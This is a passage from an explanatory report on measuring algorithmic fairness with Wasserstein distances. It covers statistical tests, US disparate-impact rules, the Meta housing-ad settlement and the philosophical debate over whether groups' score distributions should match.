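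If the model is fair in the population, R shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so multiplying it by N corrects for sample size. In large samples, N × R is then distributed as θ times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 × θ about 5% of the time.

Only repayers need to change, since the criterion ignores defaulters. Their scores rise in one group and fall in the other. The same approach can test a version of equalized odds that also requires defaulters in the two groups to have equal average scores, but that test's threshold has no simple formula and requires simulation.

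Taskesen and colleagues checked the test on a simulated model that was fair by construction, repeating it 2,000 times. At the 5% level, it wrongly found unfairness in 0.7% of samples of 100 people, 4.3% of samples of 500 and 4.1% of samples of 1,000. The test therefore gives far fewer false positives than intended in small samples, and it probably also misses real unfairness there.

They also applied the test to COMPAS data on violent reoffending, comparing Black and white defendants. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty that pulls the model towards giving everyone the same score, and varied the penalty's strength from 0 to 100. The test detected unfairness over a wide range of strengths, until the penalty was strong, by which point the models were less accurate.

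Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extended the test to models that predict amounts. They consider criteria such as equal average predictions or equal average errors. For linear regression and equal average predictions, their formula simplifies to

R = (share of one group) × (share of the other) × (gap in average predictions)² ÷ (sum of the squared coefficients)

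In this case the projection test compares only the group means, so it can't detect the difference between groups A and B.

In simulations with linear regression, Li and colleagues compared their projection test with a permutation test of the same criterion. The two detected unfairness about equally often in samples of more than 130 people, and the permutation test detected it slightly more often in smaller ones. The projection test passed a larger share of fair models at every significance level, which may explain why it missed more unfair ones in small samples. It took an average of 2.66 seconds per experiment, compared with 35.92 for the permutation test.

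They also used the test on Portuguese secondary school students, predicting final grades from 0 to 20 and comparing girls with boys. None of the six models had a significant gap in mathematics, but all six did in Portuguese, with p-values of 0.03 or less. In five of them, girls' predicted grades were 0.25 to 0.38 points higher. The sixth, a lasso regression, had a gap of only 0.07 points in the boys' favour, with a p-value of 0.01. Lasso pulls predictions towards the average, so even this small gap was probably large compared with the spread of its predictions. A gap of 0.07 points out of 20 would hardly matter to a school, even though it is statistically significant.

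Proponents of projection tests value the nearest fair data because it can help explain a result. Li and colleagues used it on house prices in 506 areas of Boston, treating areas with high and low pollution as the groups. Equalising the groups' average predictions required the largest adjustment to the share of lower-status residents. That variable's contribution was about ten times that of the next, distance to employment centres. They concluded that these variables drive the model's unfairness.

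That conclusion goes further than the method allows. In a linear model, the smallest change to the variables that shifts a prediction by a given amount changes each variable in proportion to its coefficient, so each variable's contribution is proportional to its squared coefficient. The ranking would be the same for any division of the areas into two groups, including one based on a characteristic unrelated to the residents' status. The ranking shows which variables the model is most sensitive to, in the units chosen, but not which variables differ between the groups.

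The test also depends on units, because measuring income in dollars or in thousands of dollars changes which adjustment counts as smallest. Taskesen and colleagues warn that the outcome of their test can depend on how distance between people is defined, and that nobody should adjust the definition to get a favourable result. They also caution against treating the test as a certificate of fairness. Their version tests for exact equality, so almost any model will fail with a large enough sample. Li and colleagues' version allows a tolerance.

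Projection tests can compare averages of transformed scores instead of raw scores. *Wasserstein Projection Tests* (2024) includes an experiment that passes each score through an S-shaped curve before averaging. A shallow curve makes the test close to one of equal mean scores, and a steep curve makes it close to one of equal selection rates at a cut-off. R is then the smallest average squared change in scores that achieves the chosen kind of parity.

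### The worst gap in any nearby population

Rates computed from a sample are also unreliable. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, drew 1,000 people at random from each of eight datasets and repeated this 10,000 times. The gaps between groups varied widely from sample to sample, even with the same model. The variation was especially large for HELOC, a dataset of applications for credit secured on a home.

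An auditor can choose a radius δ and report the largest gap in a chosen rate across all populations within that Wasserstein distance of the observed data. As in the projection test, people's characteristics can change but their group and outcome can't. A model passes with tolerance ε if this largest gap is at most ε. The result is an ordinary rate gap, and the Wasserstein distance only determines which populations are included.

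There are infinitely many such populations, but the one with the widest gap is easy to find. For each person, the algorithm computes how far their characteristics would have to move to reverse their decision. It then reverses the decisions that widen the gap most per unit of movement, until the total movement reaches the allowed limit. Computing the distances is the slow part, because there may be no formula for them when the model is complicated.

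For example, groups A and B have equal selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5. To favour A while changing scores as little as possible, the algorithm raises the scores of A's rejected applicants to the cut-off, then lowers the scores of B's approved applicants to it.

| Next applicant to move | Movement needed | Average movement so far, over all eight | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 25 points |
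| A, score 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 50 points |
| B, score 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.056 | 75 points |
| B, score 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.106 | 100 points |

An average movement of less than 0.02 can open a 50-point gap because all of A's scores are close to the cut-off. If both groups had B's scores, the first 25 points would take an average movement of 0.0375, six times as much as here. The worst-case gap therefore reflects some of what the selection rates at 0.5 do not show, but only in relation to the cut-off in use.

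Small groups make it harder to pass. When nobody can move by more than δ, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a model passes if

(share of people within δ of the cut-off) ÷ (smaller group's share of the population) + (gap in the sample) ≤ ε

Here the shares are those for demographic parity, and "within δ" refers to people's characteristics, not their scores. If 2% of people are within δ, the first term is 4 percentage points when the groups are equal in size and 20 points when the smaller group is 10% of the population. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still pass the full calculation.

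The paper's main guarantee is that if the sample is large enough for the chosen radius, the worst-case gap computed from it is, with high probability, at least as large as the real gap in the population. Among other conditions, the sample must contain more than α²/δ² people, where α is a constant that depends on the model and on the size of the smaller group.

To test this, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 support vector machines, a common type of classifier, on random samples of 1,000 people from HELOC, with a radius of 0.01. They treated the gap in the full dataset as the true gap. The worst-case gap was usually above the true gap, as intended, whereas the gap in the sample was often too low or too high.

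The theorem probably doesn't cover this experiment, because with 1,000 people and a radius of 0.01, α would have to be below 0.32, and the formula for α starts with a factor of 48. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one type of model. The samples also came from the same data as the "true" population, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a real change in who applies.

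The method considers only populations with the same mix of groups and the same base rates as the sample, because it does not allow anyone's group or outcome to change. If a recession cut the share of group A who repay from 50% to 30%, the new population would be outside the radius δ, however large a δ the auditor chose.

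## How do regulators and courts measure disparity?

Regulators and courts mostly measure disparity with a rate or an average, and the best-known tests would show no disparity between groups A and B. The main legal use of the earth mover's distance is a 2022 settlement between the US government and Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing advertisements, but even there the formula reduces to a comparison of shares.

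These numbers matter most in disparate impact cases, which concern practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. The plaintiff starts with statistics showing that the practice affects groups differently. A large difference does not settle the case. An employer, for example, can argue that its test is job-related and necessary for the business.

### The four-fifths rule

Four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, an agency divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, and generally treats a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70.

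Under the guidelines, a difference in selection rates that is too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it is based on only a few people. People therefore misuse the rule when they treat 0.8 as the legal line between fair and unfair, as they often do.

| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Likely reading |
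|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Passes the rule, but the gap is 4.7 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails the rule, but one more hire would close the gap |

Courts often consider statistical significance alongside the ratio of selection rates, or instead of it. Applying the ratio's 0.8 threshold to models outside employment, or to error rates, is a misuse because the U.S. Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures cover only selection for employment.

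### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. If it scores them, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio does not in itself break the law.

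The scoring rate is the selection rate at a cut-off equal to the sample median, so it doesn't measure disparity at the higher cut-offs employers usually use. In the imaginary groups C and D, 16 of the 20 people score 0.05, so the median is 0.05. Two people in each group score above it, so the ratio of scoring rates is 1. At a cut-off of 0.5, the employer would select one person from C and two from D, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.5.

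The city's first draft of the rules compared average scores instead. The median has the advantage that rescaling the scores can't change the result if their order stays the same.

### The standardised mean difference

Analysts who check lenders for discrimination often have scores or interest rates to compare, not just approvals. A common measure is

standardised mean difference = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation of everyone's scores

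Some versions use the average spread within the groups instead. US lending regulations do not require this measure or set a limit for it. Analysts often borrow a convention from psychology that treats 0.2 as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Suppose the eight applicants in A and B were applying for a job as well as a loan, with the same scores.

| Test | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
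| Four-fifths rule, cut-off of 0.5 | 50% selected | 50% selected | ratio of 1 |
| Local Law 144, sample median of 0.50 | 50% above it | 50% above it | ratio of 1 |
| Standardised mean difference | mean of 0.50 | mean of 0.50 | 0 |

A and B get the best possible result on all three tests. If the employer raised its cut-off to 0.7, the four-fifths ratio would fall to 0, and at a cut-off of 0.3 it would be 0.5. The other two results would stay the same because neither depends on the cut-off in use.

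The third test divides by the standard deviation, so a change of units doesn't affect it, but the curved rescalings described earlier still do. A would lead by 0.27 standard deviations after taking square roots, and B would lead by 0.45 after squaring.

### United States v. Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The government alleged that the algorithms Meta used to choose who sees housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. An ad aimed at a whole city could therefore reach mostly one group. Meta denied liability, and the court approved a settlement six days after the suit. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, stopped using one targeting tool for housing ads, and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

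*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the VRS works. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and it usually sets their bids for them. For a housing ad, the VRS regularly checks who has seen the ad so far, then raises or lowers the bid for the next viewer to bring the ad's audience closer to the one the advertiser asked for. The component that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's sex or race.

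The settlement compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw this ad. The comparison counts impressions, or single showings of an ad, so a person who sees the ad five times counts five times. Meta also weights each member of the eligible audience by the number of impressions they received in the past 30 days.

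Imana and colleagues write that these weights include ads from all advertisers, but Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, describes them as counting only housing ads. If Guidehouse's description is right, the baseline depends partly on Meta's past delivery of housing ads, which the government had complained about.

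The measure, which the settlement calls variance, is

variance = ½ × sum over categories of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

Guidehouse identifies this as the earth mover's distance. It has nothing to do with variance in the usual statistical sense.

Meta uses two categories for sex, men and women. If women's share of impressions rises from 50% to 60%, men's must fall from 50% to 40%. The two differences are always the same size, so half their sum is the difference in women's share, here 10 points.

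There are four categories for race and ethnicity: white, Hispanic, African American and other. An earth mover's distance needs a number for how far apart each pair of categories is, called the ground distance. Setting this number to 1 for every pair of different categories gives the settlement's formula, which is the total variation distance. Equal ground distances are a natural choice because races have no order, but the formula then measures only how many impressions would have to move, not how far.

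A variance of 10% can hide a large loss for a small group. Take an imaginary ad:

| Share of impressions | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Actual audience | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% |

The variance is 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. But African American users received only a third of their eligible share, while white users received more than theirs. Relative to their eligible shares, African American users received 0.29 times as much as white users, well below four-fifths. For sex, if half the eligible audience is women, a 10% variance corresponds to a ratio of 0.67 and a 5% variance to 0.82.

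### Targets and results

The targets concern coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold of 10% or 5%. There are separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000. When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it concluded that the system would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences. The court adopted the targets as an order, which gave them legal force, but no judge had to decide whether this was the right way to measure discrimination.

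The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. Guidehouse verified the results in reports of June 2023, October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. Each cell gives the coverage Meta achieved, in per cent, with the target in brackets.

| Period | Impressions | Sex, variance ≤10% | Sex, ≤5% | Race, ≤10% | Race, ≤5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 300 or more | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
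| | over 1,000 | 89.7 (82.6) | 81.6 (73.2) | 77.2 (72.2) | 56.7 (54.3) |
| May–Aug 2023 | 300 or more | 93.5 (84.8) | 86.7 (73.4) | 80.1 (74.0) | 57.6 (52.6) |
| | over 1,000 | 94.5 (87.2) | 89.1 (79.1) | 81.0 (76.1) | 61.6 (57.5) |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 300 or more | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
| | over 1,000 | 94.8 (91.7) | 86.9 (84.5) | 82.3 (81.0) | 63.4 (61.0) |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | 300 or more | 94.2 (90.2) | 84.2 (78.3) | 81.4 (80.1) | 59.5 (56.8) |
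| | over 1,000 | 95.5 (91.7) | 87.5 (84.5) | 82.9 (81.0) | 64.3 (61.0) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 300 or more | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |
| | over 1,000 | 95.1 (91.7) | 89.0 (84.5) | 85.5 (81.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |

Meta met all 40 targets. Its narrowest margin was 1.2 points, for race at the 10% threshold in late 2023. Even in the last period, more than a third of the ads with at least 300 impressions reached an audience whose racial make-up was over 5% away from that of the eligible audience.

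Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's to the decimal every time, but the match offers limited assurance because Guidehouse recalculated the variance from impression totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse tested other parts of the process on synthetic data. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse did not run its own ads, which limited its ability to check the totals.

### Small audiences and uncertain race

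Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count towards the targets. If another ad's eligible or actual audience had fewer than ten users on a given day, Meta did not estimate their race and left that day's impressions out of the race calculation. It did the same for users whose ZIP code was unknown or had too few residents. Guidehouse found that these omissions were too small to affect coverage.

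The 300-impression minimum does not remove chance differences. If an eligible audience is half women and each impression is equally likely to go to either sex, about 7% of ads with exactly 300 impressions would have a variance above 5%, compared with well under 1% of ads with 1,000. Real ads probably vary more, because one user often accounts for several impressions.

Measurements by race have another source of error because Meta does not ask users for their race. Meta estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes, and assigns a user to a category if the estimated probability exceeds 50%. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse tested both steps on synthetic ads.

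| Probability needed | Privacy noise | Average variance | Ads at or below 5% | Ads at or below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | yes | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% | no | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

Raising the required probability from 50% to 60% cut coverage at the 10% threshold by more than a third, although the ads were the same. Guidehouse accepted 50% as consistent with common practice but noted that the literature supports anything from 50% to 60%. The effect on real coverage may be quite different in size, because the synthetic ads were not a copy of Meta's. But since coverage depends on the probability chosen, a target of 81.0% is less precise than it looks.

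The noise usually makes Meta's results look worse, because random errors tend to push two distributions apart. Guidehouse described an exception in its fifth report. Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero, which can lower the variance for ads with few impressions and so raise coverage.

Meta also estimates the eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users. In late 2023 a software fault left about a tenth of the samples with fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the possible effect on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. In the next period, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as another type, such as credit or employment. Meta still met the targets with those ads included.

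### Meeting the target without reaching more people

Counting ad impressions instead of people can hide a disparity. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero.

Coverage also counts every ad equally, however many people it reaches. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter, using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The race target allows 19% of ads to miss the 10% threshold. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. This is a loophole in the terms, but the estimate does not show that Meta used it. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large ads, which would mostly close the loophole.

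They also tested the system itself with 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns on the VRS, and left the other unlabelled. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta can reject unlabelled housing ads. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it.

That result is weaker than it appears, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They instead used the average make-up of the audiences that their own VRS ads reached, so those ads were bound to look close to the baseline. The effects on reach and cost do not depend on the baseline. With the VRS on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.0% more. For a hair-product ad that Meta's algorithms tended to show to Black women, both groups being compared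 saw less of the ad in four of six tests. The settlement permits this, since it sets no minimum for total impressions.

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to employment and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under the employment and credit labels, Black users made up 55–60% of its audience, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. This was one ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where no court order required it.

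### After June 2026

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and Meta had agreed to meet the final targets only until then. The settlement required Meta to report every four months. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no Guidehouse report after the fifth, which covers the period to August 2024, so the published record covers less than half of the time the targets applied.

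*Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), published on 29 July 2026, set out new rules for advertisers on Meta's platforms. Housing was still a special category with its own targeting requirements. The post does not mention the VRS, so it does not show whether Meta still runs the system.

### Disparate impact rules in the United States and the EU

Since 2025 the US government has been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give it low priority and to review their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. By January 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed removing it from the main fair lending regulation, and the housing department had proposed withdrawing its own disparate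 impact rule.

Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact in hiring and housing, because agencies cannot repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Claims in lending are less secure, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact explicitly. None of these statutes contains a formula for disparity, distributional or otherwise. A plaintiff could offer a Wasserstein distance as evidence, but would have to persuade the court that it shows harm to a group, which is easier to do with a gap in approvals or interest rates.

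The EU's AI Act classes most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify a metric or a threshold. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. Without such data, or an estimate like Meta's, a provider cannot compare ethnic groups by selection rates, error rates or Wasserstein distance.

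## Should the groups' distributions match at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a lender, hospital or court should want the Wasserstein distance between groups' scores to be zero. Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about why the groups differ in the data.

### The case for matching

The argument for identical distributions has three premises.

1. Organisations reuse scores at cut-offs that nobody can foresee, as described earlier.
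2. Recorded outcomes carry past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, accept this although they oppose parity. They note that police and courts often arrest and convict Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially a minor one such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests can then overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.
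3. Decision-makers should not pass these differences on. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish two reasons for believing this. The groups may really be alike, so that the gap in the data is an error. Or the gap may be real but due to things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school.

The first premise is a reason to compare whole distributions instead of one rate, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects equal selection rates. The second justifies a correction only as large as the bias in the records, so if discrimination explains half of a gap, it justifies removing half. The case for exact matching therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

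### The case against matching

In an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) object that groups can differ in ways that matter to the decision. Their main example is diabetes screening, for which they estimated risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans had diabetes, compared with 9% of the white Americans, so the W1 between the two groups' risk estimates must be at least 0.02 if the estimates are calibrated.

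Medical researchers had suggested testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. The table compares that rule with one that equalises selection rates.

| Rule | Asian Americans tested | White Americans tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1.5% for everyone | 81% | 69% |
| Cut-off of 2.2% for Asian and 1% for white Americans | 75% | 75% |

The second rule leaves both groups worse off, because 6% of Asian Americans lose a test that their risk justifies and 6% of white Americans gain one that doctors would advise against. Matching the whole distributions would extend the problem to every cut-off. Repair by rank would lower Asian patients' estimated risks on average and raise white patients', so the estimates would no longer be calibrated.

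Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the rule with the greatest benefit violates demographic parity, because equal shares of two groups would lie above the best cut-off only by coincidence. They argue that a fair rule applies the same standard to everyone near the cut-off, whereas selection rates also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below it. This objection is even stronger for W1, which averages the gap in selection rates over all cut-offs.

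A limit on the distance could block a change that helps a disadvantaged group. COMPAS scores do not take sex into account, and in Broward County about 55% of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Calibrating the scores by sex would lower women's scores relative to men's, and courts could then detain fewer women without loss of public safety. Calibration would also widen the distance between the groups, unless women already score well above men.

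The diabetes example suits the critics' argument because a blood test is much less open to bias than an arrest record, and there are enough tests for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat college admissions separately, because places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they doubt that parity formulas would help find those standards.

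Calibration, which matching gives up, is also a weak safeguard against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants, so it estimates risk from neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated if both groups default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, yet it turns away reliable borrowers who live in risky areas. W1 would not reveal the discrimination either, because the gap in mean scores equals the difference in base rates under any calibrated model, including one built without that intent.

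### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler and colleagues explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as a student's ability, from the available measurements, such as test scores. Nobody can observe that quality directly, so everyone has to assume something about it.

One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measurements closely reflect the real differences between people. The other is "we're all equal", which Friedler and colleagues define as a small Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of the unobserved quality. They define a rule as treating groups equally when the Wasserstein distance between the decisions the groups receive is small.

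Arrest records can't settle this question. For example, suppose police arrest 120 of the 1,000 people in one group and 80 of the 1,000 people in another.

| Explanation | Offenders in first group | Share of them arrested | Offenders in second group | Share of them arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups are alike and the policing differs | 200 | 60% | 200 | 40% |
| The groups differ and the policing is alike | 240 | 50% | 160 | 50% |

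Both explanations produce the same records, so a score calibrated to arrests has a W1 of at least 0.04 under either one. If the first is true, the distance comes from policing, and matching the groups' distributions corrects it. If the second is true, matching them overstates the risk of one group and understates that of the other. Calibration and error rates can't show which explanation is true, because both are computed from the disputed records.

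Friedler and colleagues prove in general that whether the distributions should match depends on what one assumes about the groups and the measurements. If the measurements are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing the groups to match is unfair. If the groups are alike but the measurements distort them, matching avoids discrimination, while treating similar records similarly passes the distortion on. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that these assumptions contradict each other whenever the data show a gap between groups.

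Both can be false, though. If groups differ somewhat but the records exaggerate the difference, a tolerance above zero would be more accurate than either extreme. Choosing that tolerance requires an estimate of the bias from another source. Sometimes a model can predict a less biased outcome instead. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor offences.

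Evidence can't refute someone who accepts that the groups differ but thinks the difference shouldn't count. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who argues that society should compensate for people's circumstances up to some point in their lives and hold them responsible for their own choices after it. A college could set that point at birth or at the day of application. This argument suits decisions that give out something everybody wants, such as college places, but it suits diabetes screening poorly, since a person whose high risk comes from poverty still needs the test. Loans fall in between, because a loan that the borrower can't repay does harm.

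### Which differences are legitimate?

A common compromise is to match the groups' distributions only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income, using the conditional distances described earlier. The result depends heavily on the list of legitimate factors. If the list is empty, the requirement is strong demographic parity, and if it contains everything the model uses except group, any model that ignores group meets the requirement.

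US employment law allows a requirement that excludes more of one group than another if the employer shows that the job needs it. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, so the requirement was illegal.

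Relevance is harder to judge when one measurement mixes legitimate and illegitimate influences. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, race affects applicants' schooling, which affects their preparation for college and so their test scores. But schooling also affects scores directly, for example through access to test coaching. An admissions committee might accept the influence of preparation and reject that of coaching, but it sees only the score, so comparing applicants with equal scores accepts both influences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that a strict causal rule against the coaching route would, under mild conditions, force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

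### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals instead of groups. Somebody, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, specifies a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 for people who are completely different. The rule gives each person a probability of approval, M(x), and must satisfy

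|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair. This condition is individual fairness. An ordinary cut-off violates it, since people with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but have approval probabilities of 0 and 1. A lender would have to use a lottery for applicants near the cut-off.

Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity between two groups if and only if the earth mover's distance between the groups is small. This distance measures how much the people in the two groups differ under the metric d, not how much their decisions differ.

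In an imaginary example, group J has scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and group K has scores of 0.4 and 0.5. If the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.2.

1. Pair the people as cheaply as possible, 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.5. Under an individually fair rule, the approval probabilities within a pair can differ by at most 0.2.
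2. Averaging over the pairs, the selection rates can differ by at most 0.2. If the groups were 0.01 apart, the limit would be one percentage point.
3. Some individually fair rule always reaches the limit. Here, setting each person's approval probability equal to their score gives selection rates of 65% and 45%.

When the distance is large, individual fairness allows a large gap in selection rates, and a lender who also wants parity has to compromise. If a higher score may never lower the chance of approval, the only individually fair rule with equal selection rates for J and K gives all four people the same chance, regardless of their scores.

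For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and keeps similar treatment within each group but relaxes it between groups. For example, the two members of each group could have approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The person in K with a score of 0.5 then has a better chance than the person in J with a score of 0.6. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) discuss the criticism that every group fairness rule involves some hidden affirmative action of this kind. They conclude that whether this is acceptable may depend on how biased the data are and on the policy's goals.

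The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on d. If the regulator treats people with the same rank within their own groups as alike, the distance between J and K is zero, and the rule just described is individually fair. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) likewise finds that whether the two ideas are compatible depends on how one defines individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues consider the choice of d one of the hardest parts of their approach and want it to be public and open to revision.

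Zhao proves a similar result for accuracy. A predictor that treats similar people similarly is about equally accurate for both groups if the Wasserstein distance between the groups is small.

### Who gets which score

Someone who accepts parity as a goal can still object that the distance ignores who gets which score. Suppose the model swapped the scores in group B, so that the defaulters had 0.80 and 0.90 and the repayers had 0.10 and 0.20. W1 between A and B would still be 0.275 and half of B would still get loans, but every loan in B would go to a defaulter. Separate distances for repayers and defaulters would reveal the swap, since both would rise from 0.275 to 0.425. They would not reveal a swap between two repayers in B.

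Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe an imaginary college that admits a quarter of the applicants from each of two schools. At the private school, everyone has a 25% chance of admission. At the public school, the college admits only the top quarter of the class by grades. Admission rates are equal, so the college passes the four-fifths rule, but the W1 distance between the two schools' distributions of admission chances is 0.375. That distance would be the same if the college admitted the bottom quarter of the public school instead. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues therefore also measure how much the people paired across the two schools differ in their characteristics.

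*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much models can differ while the distance is still zero. Suppose two models score equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women as follows.

| Model | Men under 60 | Men over 60 | Women under 60 | Women over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

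W1 between men and women is zero in both models. Among people over 60, W1 between men and women is zero in the first model and 0.6 in the second. In effect, the first model pairs men with women of their own age, and the second pairs older men with younger women.

Kim and colleagues prove that every model with identical score distributions implies some pairing of this kind. A developer can also choose any pairing and train the model to give paired people similar scores. If their scores differ by δ on average, W1 is at most δ. A small distance can therefore result from a sensible pairing or an absurd one. On benchmark data, Kim and colleagues found that existing methods for group fairness left gaps within subsets of people.

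Their remedy is to choose first how to pair people across the groups. Pairing people with the most similar characteristics made treatment more equal within subsets. Matching on the recorded outcome as well improved predictions and came closer to equalized odds. As in individual fairness, the developer still has to decide what makes two people similar, and if the groups differ a lot, the two people in a pair can be very different.

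### Levelling down

There are also several ways to bring the distance between J and K to zero, and the distance doesn't distinguish between helping one group and harming the other.

| Change | Scores in J | Scores in K | W1 | Approved in J at a cut-off of 0.55 | Approved in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Lower J | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
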